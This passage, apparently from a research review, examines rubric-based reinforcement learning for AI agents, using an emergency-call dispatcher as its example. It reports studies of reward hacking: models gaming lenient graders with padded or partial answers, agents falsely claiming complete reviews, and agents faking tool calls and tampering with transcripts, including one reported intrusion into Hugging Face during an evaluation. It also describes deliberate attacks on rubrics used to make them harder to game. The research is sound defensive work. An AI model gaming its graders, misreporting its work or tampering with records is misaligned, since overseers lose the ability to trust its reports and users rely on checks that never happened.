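GRPO can only change the probability of text the agent wrote, and an omission has no text. Gandhi and colleagues' grader must still cite at least one step for every failed criterion, so it attributes an omission to the step where the agent should have acted. In Call D, the agent never asks about the onset, confirms the address or gives instructions. The obvious step to cite for all three is the decision to send a fast crew, because it ended the questioning. With the call's advantage at −0.2, that decision receives the whole penalty, although it is the main reason the call was safe. Training also has no better alternative to reinforce unless another attempt in the group asked the missing questions.

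Mistakes that the agent later repairs are difficult for a different reason. Suppose the agent sets a low priority too soon, asks one more question and then corrects itself. A method that scores only the ending reinforces the mistake along with the repair. Measuring progress at each turn separates the two, but looking ahead, so that a turn also gets credit for later progress, can mix them up again. Under Tao and colleagues' averaging, a mistake that lowers the score by 0.5, followed by a neutral turn and a repair that raises it by 0.9, gets a small positive credit of 0.03. The same look-ahead lets a search receive some of the credit for a page the agent opens later.

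Some steps also matter only in combination. Suppose the agent will send a fast crew only if it learns both that the pain was sudden and that the man has an aneurysm. Measuring progress towards the right decision gives all the credit to whichever question comes second. Asking what would have happened without each step gives full credit to both, since removing either changes the decision. If either fact would have been enough, the same test gives credit to neither. Splitting the credit equally seems fair in both cases, but justifying the split requires knowing what would have happened in calls that never took place.

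With a simulated caller, engineers can estimate how a step changes the chance of success by restarting the call before and after that step and letting the agent finish it many times. With twenty continuations from each point, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect the effect of most useful questions. Even that precision would require more than 200 continuations for a ten-step call, and the results would be only as realistic as the simulated caller.

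### Whether experts can label the steps

Experts may struggle to decide which steps deserve credit. The agreement studies described earlier suggest that people judge whether a step is right more reliably than they find the step that caused a failure. Finding the cause is harder because it requires working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Knowing the ending can also bias the labels, as it did for medR's language-model scorer. I would therefore stop the recording at a decision point and ask experts to compare two or three possible next actions. An expert can then judge that asking about an aneurysm is better than setting a low priority, without working out how much each earlier question contributed. If the agent left out a question, the preferred action also gives training something to reinforce. None of the training experiments in this section used experts'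 labels on steps, so it remains untested whether such comparisons would produce a better agent than a language model's citations would.

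## How agents raise a rubric score without doing better work

Giving each step its proper share of the score helps only if the score reflects the quality of the call. The score can mislead because the grader credits a criterion the agent didn't meet, such as passing "Checks consciousness and breathing" when the agent only asked "Is he all right?" A better grader helps with this, but not when the rubric omits something important. If no criterion covers delay, an agent can question a frightened woman for ten minutes and still get full marks from a grader that applies every criterion correctly.

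In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training grader's therefore comes from the grading rather than the rubrics. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and the strong grader on 92%.

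### New credit that the panel rejects

A rising score can mix real improvement with credit for things the model hasn't done. To measure the mix, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from checkpoints 25 training steps apart and picked out the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

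$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the grader newly credits an emergency agent with asking about the pain (3 points), giving instructions to follow while waiting (2 points) and confirming the address (1 point). If the whole panel rejects only the credit for the instructions, the rate is 2 of the 6 newly credited points, or 33%.

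| Subject | Weak grader, start → end of training | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

These rates probably overstate how much the models learned to game the grader. Before training, only about 10% of the weak grader's medical verdicts wrongly passed a criterion. Many newly credited criteria are borderline, because borderline verdicts change most easily between checkpoints. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, even if false ones don't become more common.

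The scores are better evidence. In the weakly graded medical run, the training grader's score kept rising, but the panel's score climbed from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The pattern was the same on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, where the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. That fall erased about a fifth of the gain (a quarter in the paper's text, but 19% in its table). The strongly graded model reached 31.6%. Weak grading therefore wasted the later part of training but left most of the earlier improvement intact. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the exploitation rate.

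The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of expert-labelled medical answers, its members had F1 scores of 80 to 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for the strong grader and 76 for the weak one. The two training graders therefore differed less when measured against the experts' labels than against the panel's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound because it counts only unanimous rejections, but the three panel models could share mistakes. Each setting also had only one training run.

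### Three kinds of grading error

Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader passed a criterion and the whole panel rejected it, then used language models to sort the cases by type of error. The examples below illustrate these errors using the emergency call.

| Grading error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Checks consciousness and breathing | Asked only whether he was awake |
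| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Tells the caller to ring back if he gets worse | Said only that an ambulance was coming |
| Accepting a loose match of topic | 29.4% | Asks whether the pain began suddenly | Asked how bad the pain was |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Its instructions already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion to pass, so a clearer instruction may not be enough. If one criterion combines consciousness and breathing, a grader may pass an answer that covers only one of them.

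A knowledgeable grader can easily mistake unstated content for stated content by filling in what a competent dispatcher must have meant. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a grading guide for clinical notes that forbids inferring undocumented facts from usual practice. Without such a rule, training gives the agent no reason to say anything the grader will assume anyway.

Loose matching has also caused problems when training models to diagnose patients. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models added rare diseases to every case to earn points, and that the grader gave higher scores to vague diagnoses that fitted many diseases.

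In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases deliberately. This allows a stronger conclusion about cause than Mahmoud and colleagues could draw from errors their graders happened to make. In one experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the planted bias, and 36.1 after training with it. The bonus equaled the researchers' threshold score for completing the task, so an ordinary grader's bias would probably do less damage.

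The model never learned to exploit two of the eight planted biases. In the other six runs, it tended to exploit a bias sooner if the favoured feature already accompanied good answers. Good emergency calls usually involve asking questions, so an agent might quickly learn that its grader rewards long interviews. This is an extrapolation from six runs, none of which involved interviews.

### A stopping signal from the model itself

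Having three large models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for when to stop training, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. A program then calculates how probable those same answers are under the model with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of }(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}})$$

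Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). If ℓ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3, and each token is typically about 26% less probable without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would with it.

A model that can see the rubric mostly follows it properly, so learning to exploit a careless grader doesn't necessarily close the gap between the answers it writes with the rubric and its ordinary answers. In the weakly graded medical run, the panel gave answers written with the rubric average scores of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with at most 0.38 for the model's ordinary answers.

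In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was not useful as a warning. Stopping at the smallest gap had a small practical benefit, though. Across three model sizes in the weakly graded medical setting, it lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training grader's peak.

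The signal also can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it only measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap between the two kinds of answers kept closing until the end, even though the final answers had become worse by another measure.

### More complete answers that are worse overall

That other measure came from grading without the rubric. The panel compared the final model from the strongly graded medical run with the original on 500 prompts. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

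| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | **5.63** |
| Factual correctness | **4.85** | 4.00 |
| Concision | **5.71** | 2.80 |
| Relevance | **5.91** | 4.82 |
| Safety | **5.76** | 5.61 |
| Overall | **4.91** | 3.89 |

The instructions for grading without the rubric contributed to this result, because they ranked an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is still a choice. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41 and the safety rating did not fall.

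One possible cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. A language model classified 12,956 criteria, and 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Another 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

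Physicians' rubrics for HealthBench are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on what a response should include and 22.5% on what it should leave out. This is consistent with the weaker reversal on HealthBench. The five-line rubric for the emergency call puts a third of its weight on avoiding an error, but it lists only one.

This evidence is correlational. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation of 0.53) and contain more false claims (0.20) than other answers to the same question. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than making each one less carefully. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

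### How adding up points rewards padding

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with another model and attributed it to how the verdicts are added up. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score for covering HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in a long text.

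Before training the model, the researchers also edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much each edit changed the reward. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Judging by these averages, an answer could drop its most important advice, name one extra item and score about six points higher. Call C got its high score the same way.

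The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they combined the verdicts. Requiring all the criteria in a group to hold raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, and giving one overall grade raised it to 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. Because these were separate training runs with the same criteria, they provide better evidence of cause than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations. But both new ways of combining verdicts left the model far below its original 54.1. Missing penalties may explain some of the remaining loss, since no criterion discouraged burying the decision in irrelevant advice.

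The study also shows that a comparison without a rubric can depend heavily on the grader. For science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in about 90%. On writing tasks, both nearly always preferred the trained model. Rubric training can therefore improve quality, and one set of graders may find a reversal that another does not.

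### Reports of checks that never happened

The experiments so far in this section all score single responses. An agent that works through a task can also gain credit by claiming to have done a step it skipped. For example, an agent that answers emergency calls might write "breathing normally" in the call record without having asked, and a grader who reads only the record would mark the criterion as met.

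*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents do something similar when they review files. The researchers gave 12 models five tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. A program checked the tool records to see whether the agent had read at least one distinctive line from every file. A language model then compared the agent's report with those records.

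| What happened | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|
| Agent read something from every file | 32.1% |
| Agent missed files and disclosed it | 13.3% |
| Agent missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| Agent missed files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

When agents missed files, they ended with a misleading report in 80.4% of runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. The missed defects came mostly from not reading the relevant lines rather than from the false claim, but the claim gave the user less reason to check. These rates may not apply to easier work, since the researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

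These figures show that agents misreport their work, but not that rubric rewards taught them to. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who can't verify the work may prefer a report that claims completeness to one that admits a gap. They also suggest that the models may have always done the work they reported during training, so the reward never distinguished doing it from claiming it. They tested neither explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributes false claims by its o3 model about the model's actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

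A false report can also lead to further mistakes. In one case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told a user that it had booked flights and added them to a calendar, although it had never verified the confirmation. If a dispatch agent told a caller that an ambulance was on its way without checking, the caller would stop looking for other help.

Giving the grader the agent's actions can expose some of these claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs at a simulated customer-support desk, including four kinds that left the final reply unchanged. A grader that received only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each of these kinds. Those flags didn't separate faulty runs from correct ones, because the grader received the same text for the matching correct runs and would flag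 them just as often. When given the actions and told to check each step, the same grader flagged every one of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

Mistakes that agents make on their own seem harder to recognise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five graders with several prompts on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Even when given the full task specification, no grader achieved an AUC above 0.65 in telling false success from true success.

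The record of an agent's actions may also be unreliable if the agent can alter it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A dispatch centre could avoid this problem by having the telephone system, rather than the agent, record the call.

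### Repeated sympathy and ritual questions

There is less evidence that agents ask questions only to satisfy a rubric. *Doctor-R1* (2025) trained an agent to interview patients and reports that, early in training, the agent sometimes repeated empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but conveyed little information. The paper also mentions that an agent might learn to ask repetitive, technically safe questions, but does not report that this happened.

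The closest observed case is ResidencyRL, whose agent worked through long lists of symptoms until the researchers penalised long conversations. Its rubric rewarded thoroughness, which probably encouraged the habit, but no experiment isolated that effect. A reward can also encourage the opposite fault, as when Murphy and Saenz's agents learned to commit to an answer after asking too few questions.

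Some designers guard against gaming that they expect but haven't measured. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, subtracts 0.6 from the reward if the agent leaves its reasoning blank, to discourage it from satisfying safety criteria that way.

Engineers could use simulated callers to measure ritual questions. After the agent asks whether the man is sweating, they could restart the call from that point many times, with the wife answering "yes" in half the runs and "no" in the other half. If neither the later questions nor the final priority differed between the two sets, the question probably served little purpose in that call. The test would need several kinds of case, because a question that makes no difference for this patient could be decisive for another.

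### When doctors' notes describe more than they did

Human professionals also record checks that observers can't confirm. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters. The physicians knew observers were recording them but thought the study was about how they spent their time. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid had tied payment to documentation since 1995, and electronic records made it easy to insert standard text.

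In the part of the note that lists symptoms by body system, the physicians documented a median of 14 systems, while the recordings supported a median of five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of all documented systems. Just over half of the notes included a blanket statement that all other systems were normal, which the researchers counted as covering all 14. Without those statements, the confirmed share was 54.2%. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems for which the note described something an observer could have seen.

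The unsupported entries were mostly for examinations less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers couldn't confirm 3 of 55 documented abdominal or urinary examinations, compared with 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations. The physicians seem to have done the relevant examinations and padded the rest of the note.

The study can't separate the padding caused by payment rules from that caused by templates or habit, because it had no comparison group with different incentives. It also covers only one training programme, and three of the original 12 physicians withdrew after learning the study's real purpose. Still, it shows why a rubric for an agent's call notes needs more than a count of completed fields, which would score a note that recorded 14 systems higher than one that accurately recorded five.

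## Revising rubrics to make them harder to game

A rubric can work well when training begins and become misleading a few hundred steps later, because the policy it scores has changed. Early on, the agent asks when the pain began in only some attempts at the emergency call, so a criterion that checks for this question separates the attempts. Once the agent asks it in every attempt, the criterion no longer affects GRPO's comparisons. The remaining score differences come from criteria the agent still fails and criteria the grader applies loosely.

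Suppose the scores of eight attempts now differ only on "Gives instructions for the wait", and the grader passes any attempt that tells the caller to stay calm. Training will make the agent more likely to tell callers this, which will also earn credit on every other call with the same criterion.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked this kind of decline in an eight-billion-parameter model that they trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained model's answers to new questions from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the score Sonnet gave fell about 22 points from its peak. The late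 science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

The methods below differ in whether they correct the grading, the list of criteria or both.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward needs to be most accurate among the best answers. Training moves the model towards high-scoring answers, so a rubric that gives full marks to both a decent answer and an excellent one soon stops helping. The paper proposes collecting answers that the model in training did not write, then having a language model turn the differences among the good ones into criteria.

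*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write deliberately bad answers, because good answers don't necessarily reveal how an agent could cheat. The method, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric that a language model wrote for the question.

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and explains the flaw.
2. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a second model confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
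3. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The grader checks that the answer now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewing model checks that the other valid criteria survive.
5. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds, or stops after three in a row without an accepted change.

For the emergency call, the attacker might write a transcript in which the agent asks every listed question and then tells the wife to drive her husband to hospital. If this transcript passes, the rubric needs another criterion.

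Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The table shows how often each kind of rubric gave the better answer the higher score, averaged over nine sets of pairs.

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it directly from the question | 70.1% |
| The attacker described flaws without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| The attacker wrote an answer without a deliberate flaw | 72.8% |
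| *Chasing the Tail*'s method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Writing out a flawed answer helped much more than asking a model to criticise its own rubric. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one benchmark, so most of the gain came from better criteria.

The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 everyday questions, with GPT-4.1 judging the results. RubricArmor led in 13 of 15 comparisons. For one model, *Chasing the Tail*'s rubrics produced a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following (40.0% against 39.6%), but a lower one after a correction for length (31.9% against 33.6%), so part of their apparent advantage came from longer answers. On HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training, RubricArmor's models scored 1.1 to 2.2 points higher than *Chasing the Tail*'s. RubricArmor's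 developers ran these comparisons, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

RubricArmor mainly addresses missing and loosely worded criteria. It can repair only flaws that its models can detect, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. If neither the attacker nor the judge can identify why sudden pain matters in an old man, no attack will expose the missing question. The experiments started with model-written rubrics, so they don't show how much the method would improve expert-written ones.

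### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from rubrics that people wrote and add to them as the policy changes. At each training step:

1. The current policy answers a question eight times, and a comparison model, either the original model or a recent version of the policy, does the same.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria.
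3. A model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The published algorithm rebuilds the list of added criteria from scratch at every step, so each new criterion is based on what the policy is currently doing. Some of these criteria target gaming directly, such as one that rewards answers for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

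| Rubric used to train Qwen2.5-7B | Score on people's criteria, general questions | Score on people's criteria, expert questions | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's criteria only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria drawn from recent pairs | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

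The last two columns cover the same general-purpose test. Correcting for length shrinks the gain over fixed rubrics from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of the improvement may reflect longer answers. The scores on people's criteria are better evidence that the method improved the answers, since those criteria stayed the same. Most of that smaller gain came from adding any criteria drawn from answers, and comparing pairs added little more. Language models judged all of these results.

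Online elicitation adds missing criteria to a rubric but doesn't change the grader, so a careless grader can misapply the new criteria as easily as the old ones. It also depends on differences between answers. If every answer omits the same question, comparing them won't show that the rubric should require it.

When revising a rubric for a research agent, the rubric writer can use the facts the agent finds as well as how it behaves. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers before writing a report. For most questions, a model first searches the web and writes criteria that apply throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's reports and the sources it found, then adds criteria that reward useful information discovered in one attempt or penalise tricks, such as copying retrieved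 text word for word to make citations look accurate. A program discards added criteria on which every attempt scores the same and keeps a limited number of those on which scores differ most between attempts.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The training method as a whole worked, but because the comparison is with the agent before reinforcement learning, it doesn't show how much changing the rubric contributed. The rubric also scores only the final report, not the searches behind it. Gandhi and colleagues' results on AppWorld come closer to isolating the effect of changing the rubric. In those results, writing new criteria during training helped more when the credit went to individual steps.

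### Revising and reweighting existing criteria

Grading can fail even when the rubric includes the right criterion. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion and had a model delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

Their method, MetaRubric, changes both the grading and the rubric:

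1. A model pairs each case with a version in which one relevant fact differs, such as the patient's age, and adapts the rubric to match.
2. The grader gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the response meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit.
3. GRPO trains the policy for a stage on that credit, along with a separate check in which a small model answers factual questions using only the response.
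4. A program gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy fails more often than average.
5. A model rewords criteria that the responses show to be unclear. A new wording takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on 20 other cases and a reviewing model finds its meaning unchanged.

Suppose the agent tells the caller that it matters when the pain began but never asks. A careless grader might give 0.8 for meeting "Asks when the pain began", but the separate score for whether the question is present would be 0, which makes the credit 0.

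The change in weights is small. If a type of criterion has a failure rate *L*, and the average rate across types is *L̄*, each update multiplies its weight by roughly

$$e^{0.1(L-\bar L)}$$

The weight of a criterion type rises by about 3% if the policy fails that type 70% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%. No weight can move more than 20% from its starting value, and a minor criterion can never outweigh a more serious one of the same type.

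The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.5 judged HealthBench-Hard, while PubMedQA has known yes, no or maybe answers and needs no judge.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard accuracy score | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 52.6% |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 10.6 | 72.4% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm | 13.3 | 76.6% |
| MetaRubric | 13.0 | 78.4% |
| MetaRubric's final rubric, kept fixed | 9.0 | Not reported |

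MetaRubric clearly beat plain GRPO, but changing only the training algorithm did nearly as well as MetaRubric on PubMedQA and slightly better on HealthBench-Hard. MetaRubric had the highest score in 19 of 21 comparisons across models and tests, but often by a small margin, and each result comes from one training run.

The last row shows that a new model trained on the finished rubric, with no further changes to the rubric, did worse than the model trained on the original. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria and weights suited to the mistakes a policy makes late in training are less useful at the beginning. If that's right, the finished rubric partly reflects one model's weaknesses, and a dispatch centre shouldn't expect to reuse it for another agent.

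### Scoring each step on a random subset

Rubric Dropout leaves every criterion as written. The grader judges each attempt against the whole list, then a program randomly removes 30% to 50% of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The program uses the same subset for every attempt in a group, so that their scores remain comparable, and draws a new subset at each step.

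To see why this might help, suppose the program drops each criterion with probability one half. One attempt leads the others by 3 points because the grader wrongly gives it credit for a stock phrase on a single heavily weighted criterion. A second leads by 3 points because it does a little better on three criteria worth 1 point each. A third sends the ambulance sooner, but no criterion covers delay.

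| Source of the advantage | Lead on the full rubric | Average lead on subsets | Share of steps with any lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, one criterion | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Better work, three criteria | 3 | 1.5 | 87.5% |
| Less delay, no criterion | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The phrase and the better work get the same average credit, but the credit for the phrase varies more, which should slow the agent in learning to rely on it. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Reducing delay never earns credit, because the list has no criterion for it and so no subset of the list can have one.

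Their main comparison used the same eight-billion-parameter model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In medicine, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, provided someone could identify the peak. The largest medical gain, 3.0 points for a four-billion-parameter model, disappeared in a second run with the same settings, which scored 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

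Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout, dropping half the criteria independently removes both only about a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. But in the one setting with two runs of each kind, dropping criteria independently did better in the earlier pair.

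The same study tested a simplified version of POW3R that gives more weight to criteria on which attempts disagree. The late medical score was 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. This is a reason for caution about DR Tulu's rule for keeping criteria, which also favours those on which attempts disagree, although DR Tulu continues to write new criteria.

Randomly dropping criteria is risky when they concern safety. With the heavier penalty of 11 points, the safe Call D scored above the dangerous Call C, but if the program drops that penalty for a step, Call C scores 10 out of 10 and Call D scores 4. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always apply, but they didn't test this. A hard constraint outside the rubric would avoid the problem.

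### Who checks the new criteria

Once a model can change the rubric, an expert who approved the first version no longer controls what the agent learns. None of these studies reports that experts reviewed the revised criteria.

| Method | Starting criteria | Source of the changes | Check on the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Model-written | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | The same model in other roles, plus the grader |
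| Online elicitation | Written by people | o3-mini | Removal of duplicates |
| DR Tulu | Mostly model-written, from web searches | GPT-4.1 | Whether the criteria separate attempts |
| MetaRubric, on HealthBench | Physicians' | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini in separate requests |

The question matters most for MetaRubric because it rewrites criteria that physicians wrote. By the end of training on HealthBench, 45.2% of the 10,448 criteria had new wording or a new label linking the two versions of a case. MetaRubric instructs the model to preserve each original requirement, and using separate requests may catch some mistakes. But GPT-5.4-mini proposes the change, supplies the reference judgements and reviews the result, so if it misunderstands what a physician meant, it can make the same mistake at each step.

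A sensible clarification can change the standard. Fan and Yoon give the example of replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The new wording stops an agent from earning credit for a vague remark about regional differences, but it could also penalise an agent that already knows where the patient lives. A grader will find the second version easier to apply, but only the physician can say which one they intended. Making criteria easier to check does more harm when they describe tacit knowledge. A model might turn "Notices that the caller sounds unusually frightened" into "Asks whether the caller is frightened", which is clearer but no longer tests whether the agent noticed the fear.

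Adding criteria keeps the experts' wording intact but reduces their influence on the score. Rezaei and colleagues used general rubrics with an average of 10.4 criteria, and their method adds about eight more. If the additions carry similar weights, the original criteria account for about 57% of the available points. People had graded answers against the original criteria so that the researchers could choose a reliable grader, but a language model analysed the additions.

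At one minute per criterion, one physician would need about 79 hours to review all 4,727 of MetaRubric's revised criteria. Online elicitation would generate roughly 36,000 criteria over three passes through 1,500 general questions. Reviewing those at the same rate would take about 600 hours, and training would have to wait for approval at every step.

To save expert time, a grader could score the same set of calls under the old and new wording, and experts could review only the calls where the verdict changed. A dispatcher would then decide whether a particular call deserved credit, which is easier than guessing how a grader will interpret a sentence. This approach would suit MetaRubric because its rubric changes only between stages of training, so an expert could reject a revision before it affected the policy. A review at the end of training would be too late, since the agent would already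 have learned from every intermediate version.

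## Checking a rubric against experts and real outcomes

An expert who approves every revision can keep a rubric close to what she meant, but her approval doesn't show that an agent trained on the rubric handles calls any better. The table lists four ways to check whether the agent has improved, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the automated grader with experts | The grader applies the criteria as experts would | Missing criteria and mistakes that the experts share |
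| Have experts who didn't write the rubric judge whole calls without it | The calls seem better to people who aren't looking for particular items | Facts that never reached the record |
| Estimate results from past records | How a policy close to past practice would probably have done | Unrecorded reasons for past decisions, and choices that experts rarely made |
| Run a prospective trial | Whether people fare better when the system is in use | Rare harms and effects that appear after the trial ends |

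### Agreement between the grader and experts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared experts with a grader that uses RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health agents that draw on data such as sleep records and blood tests. One physician and eight health researchers and engineers developed the criteria while reviewing about 4,000 real user questions. For each new question, a language model picks the criteria that apply, and the grader scores the agent's answer against them.

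Another panel, made up of one physician and five other health experts, provided the human judgements. The intraclass correlation with this panel was 0.876 for RubricsTree and 0.291 for an older method that grades answers on broad principles. The version of the statistic in the paper, ICC3, normally ignores consistent differences in strictness between raters. It can be written as

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{disagreement}}}$$

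The first variance comes from real differences between the answers, and the second from raters' disagreements about particular answers. At 0.876, the first is about seven times the second, while at 0.291 it is less than half. A grader that gave every answer two points more than the experts did would still get a perfect 1, and the extra points wouldn't affect GRPO's comparisons.

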